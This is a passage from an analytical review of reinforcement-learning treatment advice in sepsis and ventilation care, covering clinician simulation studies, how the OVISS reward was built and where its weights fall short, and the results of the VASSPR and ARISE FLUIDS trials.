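Much of the same team then ran a more realistic test, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors each assessed six patients and prescribed doses before and after seeing the advice. They also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the advice. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made two of the six recommendations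 each doctor saw unsafe, meaning an extreme overdose or underdose, a definition similar to the one in their earlier safety study of the AI Clinician. One unsafe recommendation was a large vasopressor increase for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They either stopped or asked for a senior colleague's opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. They changed their own prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the advice. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had stopped the unsafe advice gave in and accepted it.

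Doctors would probably catch fewer of the subtler errors in learned policies. The AI Clinician's critics, for example, worried about moderate doses of vasopressor for patients with normal blood pressure, which are much harder to notice than a tenfold overdose.

Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, or about 44 of 152. They stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe ones, so roughly four in ten of the recommendations they stopped were safe by the researchers' definition. If only 5% of a program's advice were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, nearly nine in ten of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Stopping a safe recommendation could still be right, because a dose can avoid both extremes and be worse than the doctor's own. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that doctors could be wrong to stop a recommendation. The researchers designed the unsafe doses to look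 wrong to most clinicians, but nobody knows the best dose in sepsis, and a program that improved on current practice would sometimes look wrong to most clinicians too.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyses data from the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses gave usable recordings. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The screen also showed four explanations, including the difference in Q-value between the recommended dose and the alternatives, and the predicted change in short-term mortality. The doctors' eyes settled on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group.

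The researchers used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case. A doctor who studied the explanations closely would have found little in them to show that a dose was dangerous, so the experiment cannot rule out that better explanations would help.

### Better decisions from poor advice

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested whether advice improves decisions in difficult cases. Their program finds 100 similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest in-hospital death rate among them, without using RL. The team first estimated the program's performance from patient records, using the 2017 sepsis reward without the lactate term. The program scored higher than clinicians overall, but not in cases where the plausible treatments differed widely.

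The team then gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex cases each, with advice for all but one. Five experts had already rated every available treatment without seeing the program's advice. The table shows how often the physicians chose a treatment with the experts' highest rating for that patient, and how often they would have done so by always following the advice:

| What physicians saw | Their own choices | Always following the advice |
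|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did much better than the recommendation alone. They may also have done better than physicians who saw no advice, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077 after adjustment for multiple comparisons).

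The physicians often chose a treatment one step away from the recommendation, for example by keeping the fluid plan and changing the vasopressor. When the advice was poor, these treatments had the top rating far more often than treatments further away. Several physicians wrote that the advice had made them think again about the patient. A bad recommendation can therefore contribute to a good decision even when the physician does not accept it.

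The advice also led some physicians to make worse choices. Physicians who saw it chose exactly the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for those who had not seen it. The team found no clear sign that this increase was smaller when the advice was poor.

Offering a choice did not help, which weakens the case for listing several sepsis doses of similar value and letting the doctor pick. Some doctors disliked getting opposing suggestions with similar confidence. However, the program had selected the options only by their estimated risk of death. The experiment did not test a list that also showed the risk of kidney failure or lost fingers, which would give doctors more reason to prefer one option over another.

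The experts' ratings are not a neutral standard either, because each expert had to decide what counted as help. The seven-point scale ran from "most likely harm the patient" to "most likely help the patient". The experts had to discuss 28 of the 88 treatments because their ratings differed by more than three points. They may have disagreed about what the treatments do, what the patient needs most, or both.

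### Did clinicians question the goal?

In the 2023 think-aloud study, Sivaraman and colleagues told clinicians at the start that the program's doses would "optimize mortality based on historical data". They drew four main themes from the clinicians' comments, none of which concerned this choice of goal. Eleven clinicians wanted bedside information, such as an ultrasound scan or the patient's response to having their legs raised, which helps show whether more fluid will work. Eight expected the program to follow the treatment guidelines. Others objected to its odd doses, and one compared 75 mL of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Several wanted good evidence that using the program improves outcomes.

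The physicians in the larger 2026 experiment also knew the goal, because the screen described the recommended treatment as having the lowest risk of death. Of the 158 who left written comments, only three asked for goals besides survival, while 23 asked for a causal explanation of the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues had asked for general impressions of the program, so the other 155 did not necessarily think survival was enough. A doctor who finds the recommended dose absurd, or who does not believe the estimated risks, can reject the advice without considering its goal.

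One case shows why the goal could matter. A 51-year-old man with pancreatic cancer that had spread to his liver had refused resuscitation and intubation but otherwise wanted aggressive treatment so that he could go home and spend time with his family. The program ranked his treatments by deaths in hospital, so it gave no extra credit for getting him home sooner or in good enough condition to enjoy the time.

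Goals came up more often when researchers asked clinicians what information would help them. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) followed six ICU teams on their morning rounds, then watched 25 doctors in specialist training think aloud about four complex sepsis cases. Some displays predicted the risk of death, and others the chance that the patient would be on a vasopressor 12 hours later. One doctor called mortality "the appropriate outcome", because nothing else matters if the patient dies. Another thought less about death than about "how are we going to get them off pressors?" Doctors who found mortality less useful suggested predicting intubation or the time when vasopressors could stop. They thought the risk of death might be more helpful when a patient first arrives, or when discussing goals of care with the family.

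A designer could easily misread these answers, because a doctor may want a patient off vasopressors either because the drugs cause harm or because coming off them is a sign of recovery. If the doctor values it only as a sign of recovery, a survival reward already covers that goal, and a separate weight for coming off the drugs would count the same benefit twice. If the doctor also wants to spare survivors the drugs' side effects, the reward needs a separate weight for those effects.

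Some differences of opinion depend on the patient. A clinician from a neurological ICU told Sivaraman and colleagues that protecting the brain can take precedence over the blood pressure targets in sepsis protocols. A reward with one fixed pressure target would penalise that deliberate choice.

Clinicians also use treatment to learn about the patient. Many gave a small amount of fluid to see what happened, and one explained that "response to treatment is diagnostic information". Physicians in the larger experiment could choose plans of this kind, such as giving fluid and adding a vasopressor only if the fluid failed. The program could not recommend such plans because it could choose only fixed combinations of treatments for the next four hours. A physician could therefore agree with the goal set for the program and still have to depart from its advice.

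### What acceptance can show

A hospital that chose between two programs by how often clinicians accept their advice could pick the one with the wrong weights. Suppose the first program gives advice on 100 decisions. In 80 of them, any sensible weights lead to the same dose, and clinicians accept it. In the other 20, the choice of weights matters, and the program's weights lead to a dose that the clinicians think is wrong, but they are busy or unsure and defer to it half the time. They therefore accept 90% of the advice. Suppose the second program has exactly the clinicians' weights but lacks bedside findings that would change the right dose in a quarter of cases. If the clinicians always act on those findings, they accept only 75% of its advice.

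The experiments show signs of both problems. The two junior doctors who gave in to the nurse had already judged the advice unsafe, so their final answers reflected pressure rather than a change in what they valued. In the 2023 think-aloud study, one clinician rejected an early vasopressor, saying "We never jump straight to vasopressors", a rule that may come from good evidence, habit, or both.

Acceptance also depends on the type of decision. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports, from a survey of 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians and 11 interviews, that clinicians were sceptical of AI for steps that a protocol already covers and more open to it for later choices of fluid and vasopressor. A program could therefore raise its acceptance rate by advising on different decisions, with no change to its reward.

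Researchers are now using agreement with clinicians to judge ventilation advice in real ICUs. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* is the protocol for an observational study in several countries. Its main measure is the share of time that clinicians' ventilator settings match the program's recommendations. This can reveal advice that is far from normal practice before anyone relies on it. But a program that merely copied clinicians would get a nearly perfect score, and any improvement on their decisions would lower it. The study will also record ventilator-free days, quality of life and psychological stress, with follow-up to 180 days.

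Agreement is even harder to interpret when clinicians' opinions have already shaped the program. VentPilot learned from intensivists' preferences, so if similar intensivists accept its advice, this may only show that they share those preferences.

None of these experiments tested whether clinicians agree with the weights a program gives to different treatment goals. Such a test would have to keep the predicted outcomes the same and change only the weights. Researchers could show doctors the survival and complication rates for each treatment, then compare their responses to recommendations from two different rewards. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* came closest, showing some doctors predictions of death and others predictions of vasopressor use. But it collected only five or six decisions for each combination of case and display, too few to show whether the choice of outcome changed the treatment.

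## Have randomised trials supported the advice?

Two large trials published in 2026 tested sepsis treatments of the kind that RL programs recommend. In one, starting vasopressin earlier did not improve survival. In the other, patients who received less fluid and earlier vasopressors spent no more days alive and out of hospital. Neither trial used a program to choose treatments, so they tested the general direction of the advice rather than the programs themselves.

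### OVISS: vasopressin for 87% of patients

Clinicians add vasopressin when norepinephrine does not raise blood pressure enough, but the guidelines do not give a norepinephrine dose at which to start it (de Nadal, 2026, *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*). In OVISS, Kalimouttou and colleagues looked for a rule for when to start vasopressin in the records of 14,453 patients already on norepinephrine. They trained their program on 3,608 patients in California and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Every hour, for up to five days, the program chose whether to start vasopressin, but it did not choose the dose or when to stop.

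| When vasopressin was started (medians) | Clinicians | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who received it | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The median start was one hour sooner overall but one hour later in the Boston records, so "earlier" describes this advice only loosely. The larger change is that the program would have given vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients. Many of the extra patients probably had milder shock and never needed much norepinephrine, which would lower the median dose by itself. The table therefore doesn't mean that a patient who received vasopressin at 0.37 would have received it at 0.20 under the program.

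### What the reward paid for

The Bottom Line's *OVISS* (2025), a review by Hrishee Vaidya for a critical care website, lists the points in the reward:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death in hospital | −20, at the last hour of the record |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| SOFA falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Mean arterial pressure rises from below 65 mmHg to 65 or more over the next four hours | +1 |
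| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

Kalimouttou and colleagues call the coefficients "predetermined" but don't say who chose them. The Bottom Line considers the values arbitrary and gives an example in which two patients with different outcomes both total 24 points. One leaves the ICU alive after 24 hours and earns 24 points for survival. The other dies there after 44 hours, earning 44 points and losing 20.

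The review adds that looking several hours ahead counts some improvements more than once. If the program checks the SOFA score every hour, a single lasting fall of one point shows up in six consecutive checks and earns 18 points, almost as many as are deducted for a death. A lasting cut in norepinephrine earns 4 points in the same way.

Vasopressin partly replaces norepinephrine. If a patient on 0.12 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine starts vasopressin, the nurse may be able to lower the norepinephrine to 0.08. The standard SOFA score drops by one point when norepinephrine falls to 0.1 or below, and it doesn't count vasopressin. Before discounting, the swap could earn 18 + 4 = 22 points, more than the penalty for a death, even if the patient's circulation needed as much support as before. The reward also has no term for vasopressin's cost or side effects, so it favours recommending the drug to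 almost everyone.

### Lower odds of death in the records

The team also found that when the clinician's decision in a given hour matched the program's advice, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower than when it did not (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the patients in the 227 hospitals died. If the same ratio held throughout their stays, and if the advice caused the difference, mortality would fall to roughly 35%.

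There are several reasons to doubt that matching care itself reduced deaths. Patients whose care matched the program's advice also had less than half the odds of needing dialysis or a similar treatment (odds ratio 0.47), although earlier randomised trials of vasopressin had found little improvement in kidney problems. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole mortality result if it made both matching care and survival about 1.46 times as likely. Differences in severity that the records capture poorly could have an effect that large. Even among patients who received vasopressin and for whom the program recommended it, only 14% started it in the recommended hour.

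The mortality result also depended on the weights. It lost statistical significance when the team weighted every part of the reward equally, and it also did so with two-hour steps. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.11. Losing significance makes the original figure look less secure, though it does not prove that the advice became worse.

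A much simpler rule can show a stronger association. De Nadal's study examined 155 patients at one hospital, where the protocol was to start vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. After adjustment, the odds ratio for death was 0.44 when doctors followed the protocol, compared with 0.81 for OVISS. The published percentages imply that 63 of the 98 patients treated according to protocol never reached the threshold, while 38 of the other 57 reached it but did not receive vasopressin. The first group therefore included many more patients with mild shock, and adjustment may not have removed the difference. De Nadal warns against interpreting the result as causal.

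Some clinicians nonetheless took OVISS as evidence for earlier treatment. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive care doctor Natalie Achamallah said the study did not show that RL makes these decisions better than clinicians, but she thought it did show that outcomes are better when vasopressin starts at much lower norepinephrine doses. An article in ICU Management & Practice (2025) likewise placed OVISS in "an increasingly coherent narrative" in favour of early, targeted use. A trial could test whether starting vasopressin earlier improves outcomes without using the algorithm.

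### VASSPR: starting at 0.1 or at 0.4

Intermountain Health, a hospital group based in Salt Lake City, had begun enrolling patients in that trial in February 2024, a year before the OVISS paper appeared. The trial is called Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) and is listed as NCT06217562 in Syfrah (2024), a copy of the public trial registry.

The trial's *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan* (Peltan, Groat, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) describes two strategies for when to add vasopressin. One recommended adding it when the dose of norepinephrine, or its equivalent in similar drugs, reached 0.1 µg/kg/min, and the other recommended waiting until 0.4 µg/kg/min. Each hospital switched between the strategies month by month in a random order. The dose of vasopressin was the same in both, and clinicians could depart from the recommendation. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

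The results appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026. According to Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026), the trial included 3,959 adults with septic shock at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Survival, length of stay and other measures of recovery did not differ significantly between the strategies. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the early strategy. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports no benefit for mortality or other outcomes.

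Neither news report gives the death rates or their confidence interval, but the trial's size allows a rough estimate of its precision. With about 1,980 patients per strategy and an assumed mortality of 30%, the 95% interval would extend about three percentage points either side of the observed difference, or somewhat more because whole hospitals switched together. A true benefit of six points, roughly what the OVISS figures imply, should have been detectable if the two strategies had led to different treatment for every patient.

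The two strategies would not have treated every patient differently. A patient whose norepinephrine dose never reached 0.1 would get no vasopressin under either strategy, and one whose dose passed 0.4 within an hour would get it almost as soon under both. If only half of the patients received different care, a six-point benefit in that half would appear as three points overall, close to the limit of what the trial could detect. VASSPR is therefore strong evidence against a large benefit from a lower threshold as a general policy, but weaker evidence against a moderate benefit for the patients whose treatment the lower threshold changed.

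### Why the trial did not test the OVISS rule

VASSPR's thresholds depended only on the norepinephrine dose, while the OVISS program used 14 hourly measurements. The four that influenced its advice most were the norepinephrine dose, the SOFA score, lactate and the time since shock began. Such a program can give different advice for two patients on the same dose, and a trial of fixed thresholds cannot show whether that helps.

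An invented example makes the difference clear. Take 200 patients whose norepinephrine dose peaks at 0.15 µg/kg/min. Vasopressin would save four lives among the 100 patients in group X and cost four among the 100 in group Y:

| Strategy | Deaths in group X | Deaths in group Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.1 | 26 | 34 | 60 |
| Wait until 0.4 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Treat only group X | 26 | 30 | 56 |

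A trial of the two thresholds would find no difference, although a rule that could tell the groups apart would beat both.

OVISS may have found such a rule, but it recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, so most of any advantage would have to come from timing. Its recommended starting doses varied widely, with a quarter at 0.08 or lower, below VASSPR's early threshold, and a quarter at 0.45 or higher, above the late one. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* also reports that outcomes worsened when clinicians started vasopressin earlier than the program advised. A supporter could argue that 0.1 was too early for many of the patients in VASSPR.

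The evidence for this comes from the same kind of records as the original claim, with the same risk of confounding. One of the OVISS team's own checks fits the trial better. The team tested a rule that would start vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began and, as they expected, found no link with survival (odds ratio 1.10, confidence interval 0.94 to 1.30). Since VASSPR, the case for the program depends on its ability to pick the right moment for each patient, because the trial undercut the belief that more and earlier vasopressin helps patients on average. Nobody has tested that ability prospectively.

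If survival is about the same either way, the choice of when to start depends on other goals. Ithan Peltan, who led VASSPR, concluded that doctors can safely wait and spare some patients an expensive infusion. The OVISS reward would favour starting early, because it adds points when norepinephrine falls. Side effects might also matter, but there is little evidence on how timing affects them. In de Nadal's study, nine of 19 patients who started vasopressin below the threshold developed atrial fibrillation, compared with five of 38 whose doctors withheld it above the threshold. Those numbers are very small, and the guideline panel had judged from randomised trials that vasopressin probably reduces atrial fibrillation.

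### ARISE FLUIDS: less fluid and earlier vasopressors

The AI Clinician advised less fluid and more vasopressor than patients had received. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald, Howe and colleagues, 2026) reports ARISE FLUIDS, a trial of a similar strategy. The trial randomised 1,000 patients with septic shock in emergency departments and analysed 963, because 37 had not consented to the use of their data.

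All of the patients had already received one to two litres of fluid and still had low blood pressure. In the vasopressor group, doctors stopped giving fluid and started a vasopressor at once, with small amounts of extra fluid if the patient needed it. In the fluids group, they gave up to another litre, then more if necessary, and added vasopressors later. Critical Care Reviews, which summarises trials for intensive care staff, gives the main figures:

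| | Vasopressor group | Fluids group |
|---|---|---|
| Median fluid in 24 hours | 1,140 mL | 2,248 mL |
| Started a vasopressor within 24 hours | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, up to day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Deaths by day 28 | 62 (12.9%) | 48 (10.0%) |
| Deaths by day 90 | 79 (16.4%) | 69 (14.4%) |
| Fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema) | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 76.5% | 67.8% |

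The main outcome was days alive and out of hospital. Like ventilator-free days, it combines survival and length of care in one number, and anyone who died before day 90 scored zero. The difference between the medians was 0.0 days, with a confidence interval from 2.7 days fewer to 2.7 days more. One infectious disease clinician wrote on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal that the nearly identical outcomes suggest "the debate can be put aside". However, the vasopressor group had 14 more deaths by day 28 and ten more by day 90.

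### How the same median can go with more deaths

A median is the value for the middle patient, so it can stay the same when patients below the middle do worse. Here are seven invented patients, first with one death and then with more:

| Days alive and out of hospital | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 40, 60, 76, 80, 82, 84 | 76 | 60.3 |
| 0, 0, 60, 76, 80, 82, 84 | 76 | 54.6 |
| 0, 0, 0, 76, 80, 82, 84 | 76 | 46.0 |

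Deaths rise from one to three, but the median does not change because the extra deaths are among patients who would have had long hospital stays. These are often the sickest patients and the most likely to die if a treatment is slightly worse.

An RL program would normally maximise the mean, which does fall with each death but rises when survivors go home sooner. Suppose survivors average 75 days out of hospital and 14.4% of patients die, as in the fluids group. The mean is then 0.856 × 75 = 64.2 days. If 16.4% die, the mean is the same when survivors average 76.8 days. With this mean as the reward, sending survivors home just under two days sooner would therefore offset two more deaths per hundred patients.

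Peake and colleagues chose the trial's size to detect a difference of seven days, not a small difference in deaths. *ARISE FLUIDS* (Morgenstern, 2026), an appraisal for emergency doctors, notes that mortality was slightly but not significantly higher in the vasopressor group and that the trial was relatively small. The relative risk of death by day 28 was 1.29 (confidence interval 0.91 to 1.85), so the true effect could be a small reduction in deaths or a large increase. A trial would need about 10,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 14.4% and 16.4% mortality.

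The extra deaths may well be due to chance. The gap narrowed between day 28 and day 90, and the risk of death was the same with generous and sparing fluid in the four earlier trials pooled for the sepsis guideline. But a reader who saw only the 76 days would not know about the gap, which is visible because the researchers also reported deaths separately.

The separate results also show that someone has to weigh the goals even after a randomised trial. At face value, the vasopressor strategy prevented 4.4 cases of pulmonary oedema and led to two more deaths per hundred patients. It would be the better choice only if one death were no worse than 2.2 cases of oedema, and few people would accept that. If the true difference in deaths is zero, the strategy looks attractive, although it sends more patients to intensive care. The oedema figures are also uncertain, because the doctors who reported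 the cases knew which treatment each patient had received.

### What ARISE FLUIDS means for learned sepsis policies

ARISE FLUIDS weakens the argument that less fluid and earlier vasopressors help the average patient in early septic shock. The trial did not test the AI Clinician's doses, which covered up to 72 hours and included low-dose vasopressors for patients who were not in shock.

The trial also left out many of the patients for whom a personal recommendation might matter most. Morgenstern reports that about half of the 2,080 eligible patients did not enter the trial. The most common reasons were that the patient clearly needed more fluid, or had heart or kidney disease that made more fluid dangerous. Doctors had already tailored treatment to these patients, so a program that only reproduced their decisions would be right without improving care.

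Among the patients who did enter the trial, the researchers found no subgroups that reliably responded differently. In patients with lactate of 3 mmol/L or more, the vasopressor group had two fewer days alive and out of hospital, but the confidence interval ran from 6.9 fewer to 1.6 more. With intervals that wide, the trial could have missed the kind of difference a personalised policy needs, which shows how hard such differences are to find even with randomised patients.

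Trials support one part of the ventilation advice, VentAI's tendency to recommend small breaths. But the ARDS Network trial was about two decades old when VentAI appeared, so this advice was already established. The British oxygen trial does not support VentAI's tendency to recommend less oxygen.

### Tests of the programs themselves

Kalimouttou and colleagues tested OVISS only on past records, and they write that bedside use requires randomised trials. The main studies of VentAI, DeepVent and VentPilot also relied on past records. Doctors have used versions of the AI Clinician in written cases and seen AI advice in a simulated ward, but none of those experiments changed a real patient's treatment. IntelliLung's planned study will take place in working ICUs, but it is observational and cannot establish whether following the advice improves outcomes.

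Reinforcement learning has been tested in randomised trials in other areas of medicine. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite the REINFORCE trial, in which a program personalised messages to help people take their medication. A poorly chosen message does much less harm than a poorly chosen vasopressor dose, and the program can try another the next day.

A trial at the Cleveland Clinic shows how researchers could test a vasopressin program. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a pilot in which the electronic record system randomises about 300 patients to early or standard vasopressin. The timing depends on the norepinephrine dose, as in VASSPR, not on a learned policy. But the same system could randomise whether clinicians see a program's recommendation.

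Such a trial would need a third group, treated by a simple threshold such as 0.2 µg/kg/min, to show whether individual advice adds anything. If the program's patients did better than those under usual care but no better than those under the threshold, hospitals could use the threshold instead. The Bottom Line supports a clinical evaluation with a human checking each decision, but warns that the choice to start vasopressin interacts with everything else the team is doing. It also notes that the OVISS algorithm could recommend vasopressin in situations where clinicians had never used it, with no penalty for doing so. The researchers would have to decide beforehand which of those recommendations a doctor should block, and count the blocked ones as part of the result, since patients might be safe only because doctors overruled the program.
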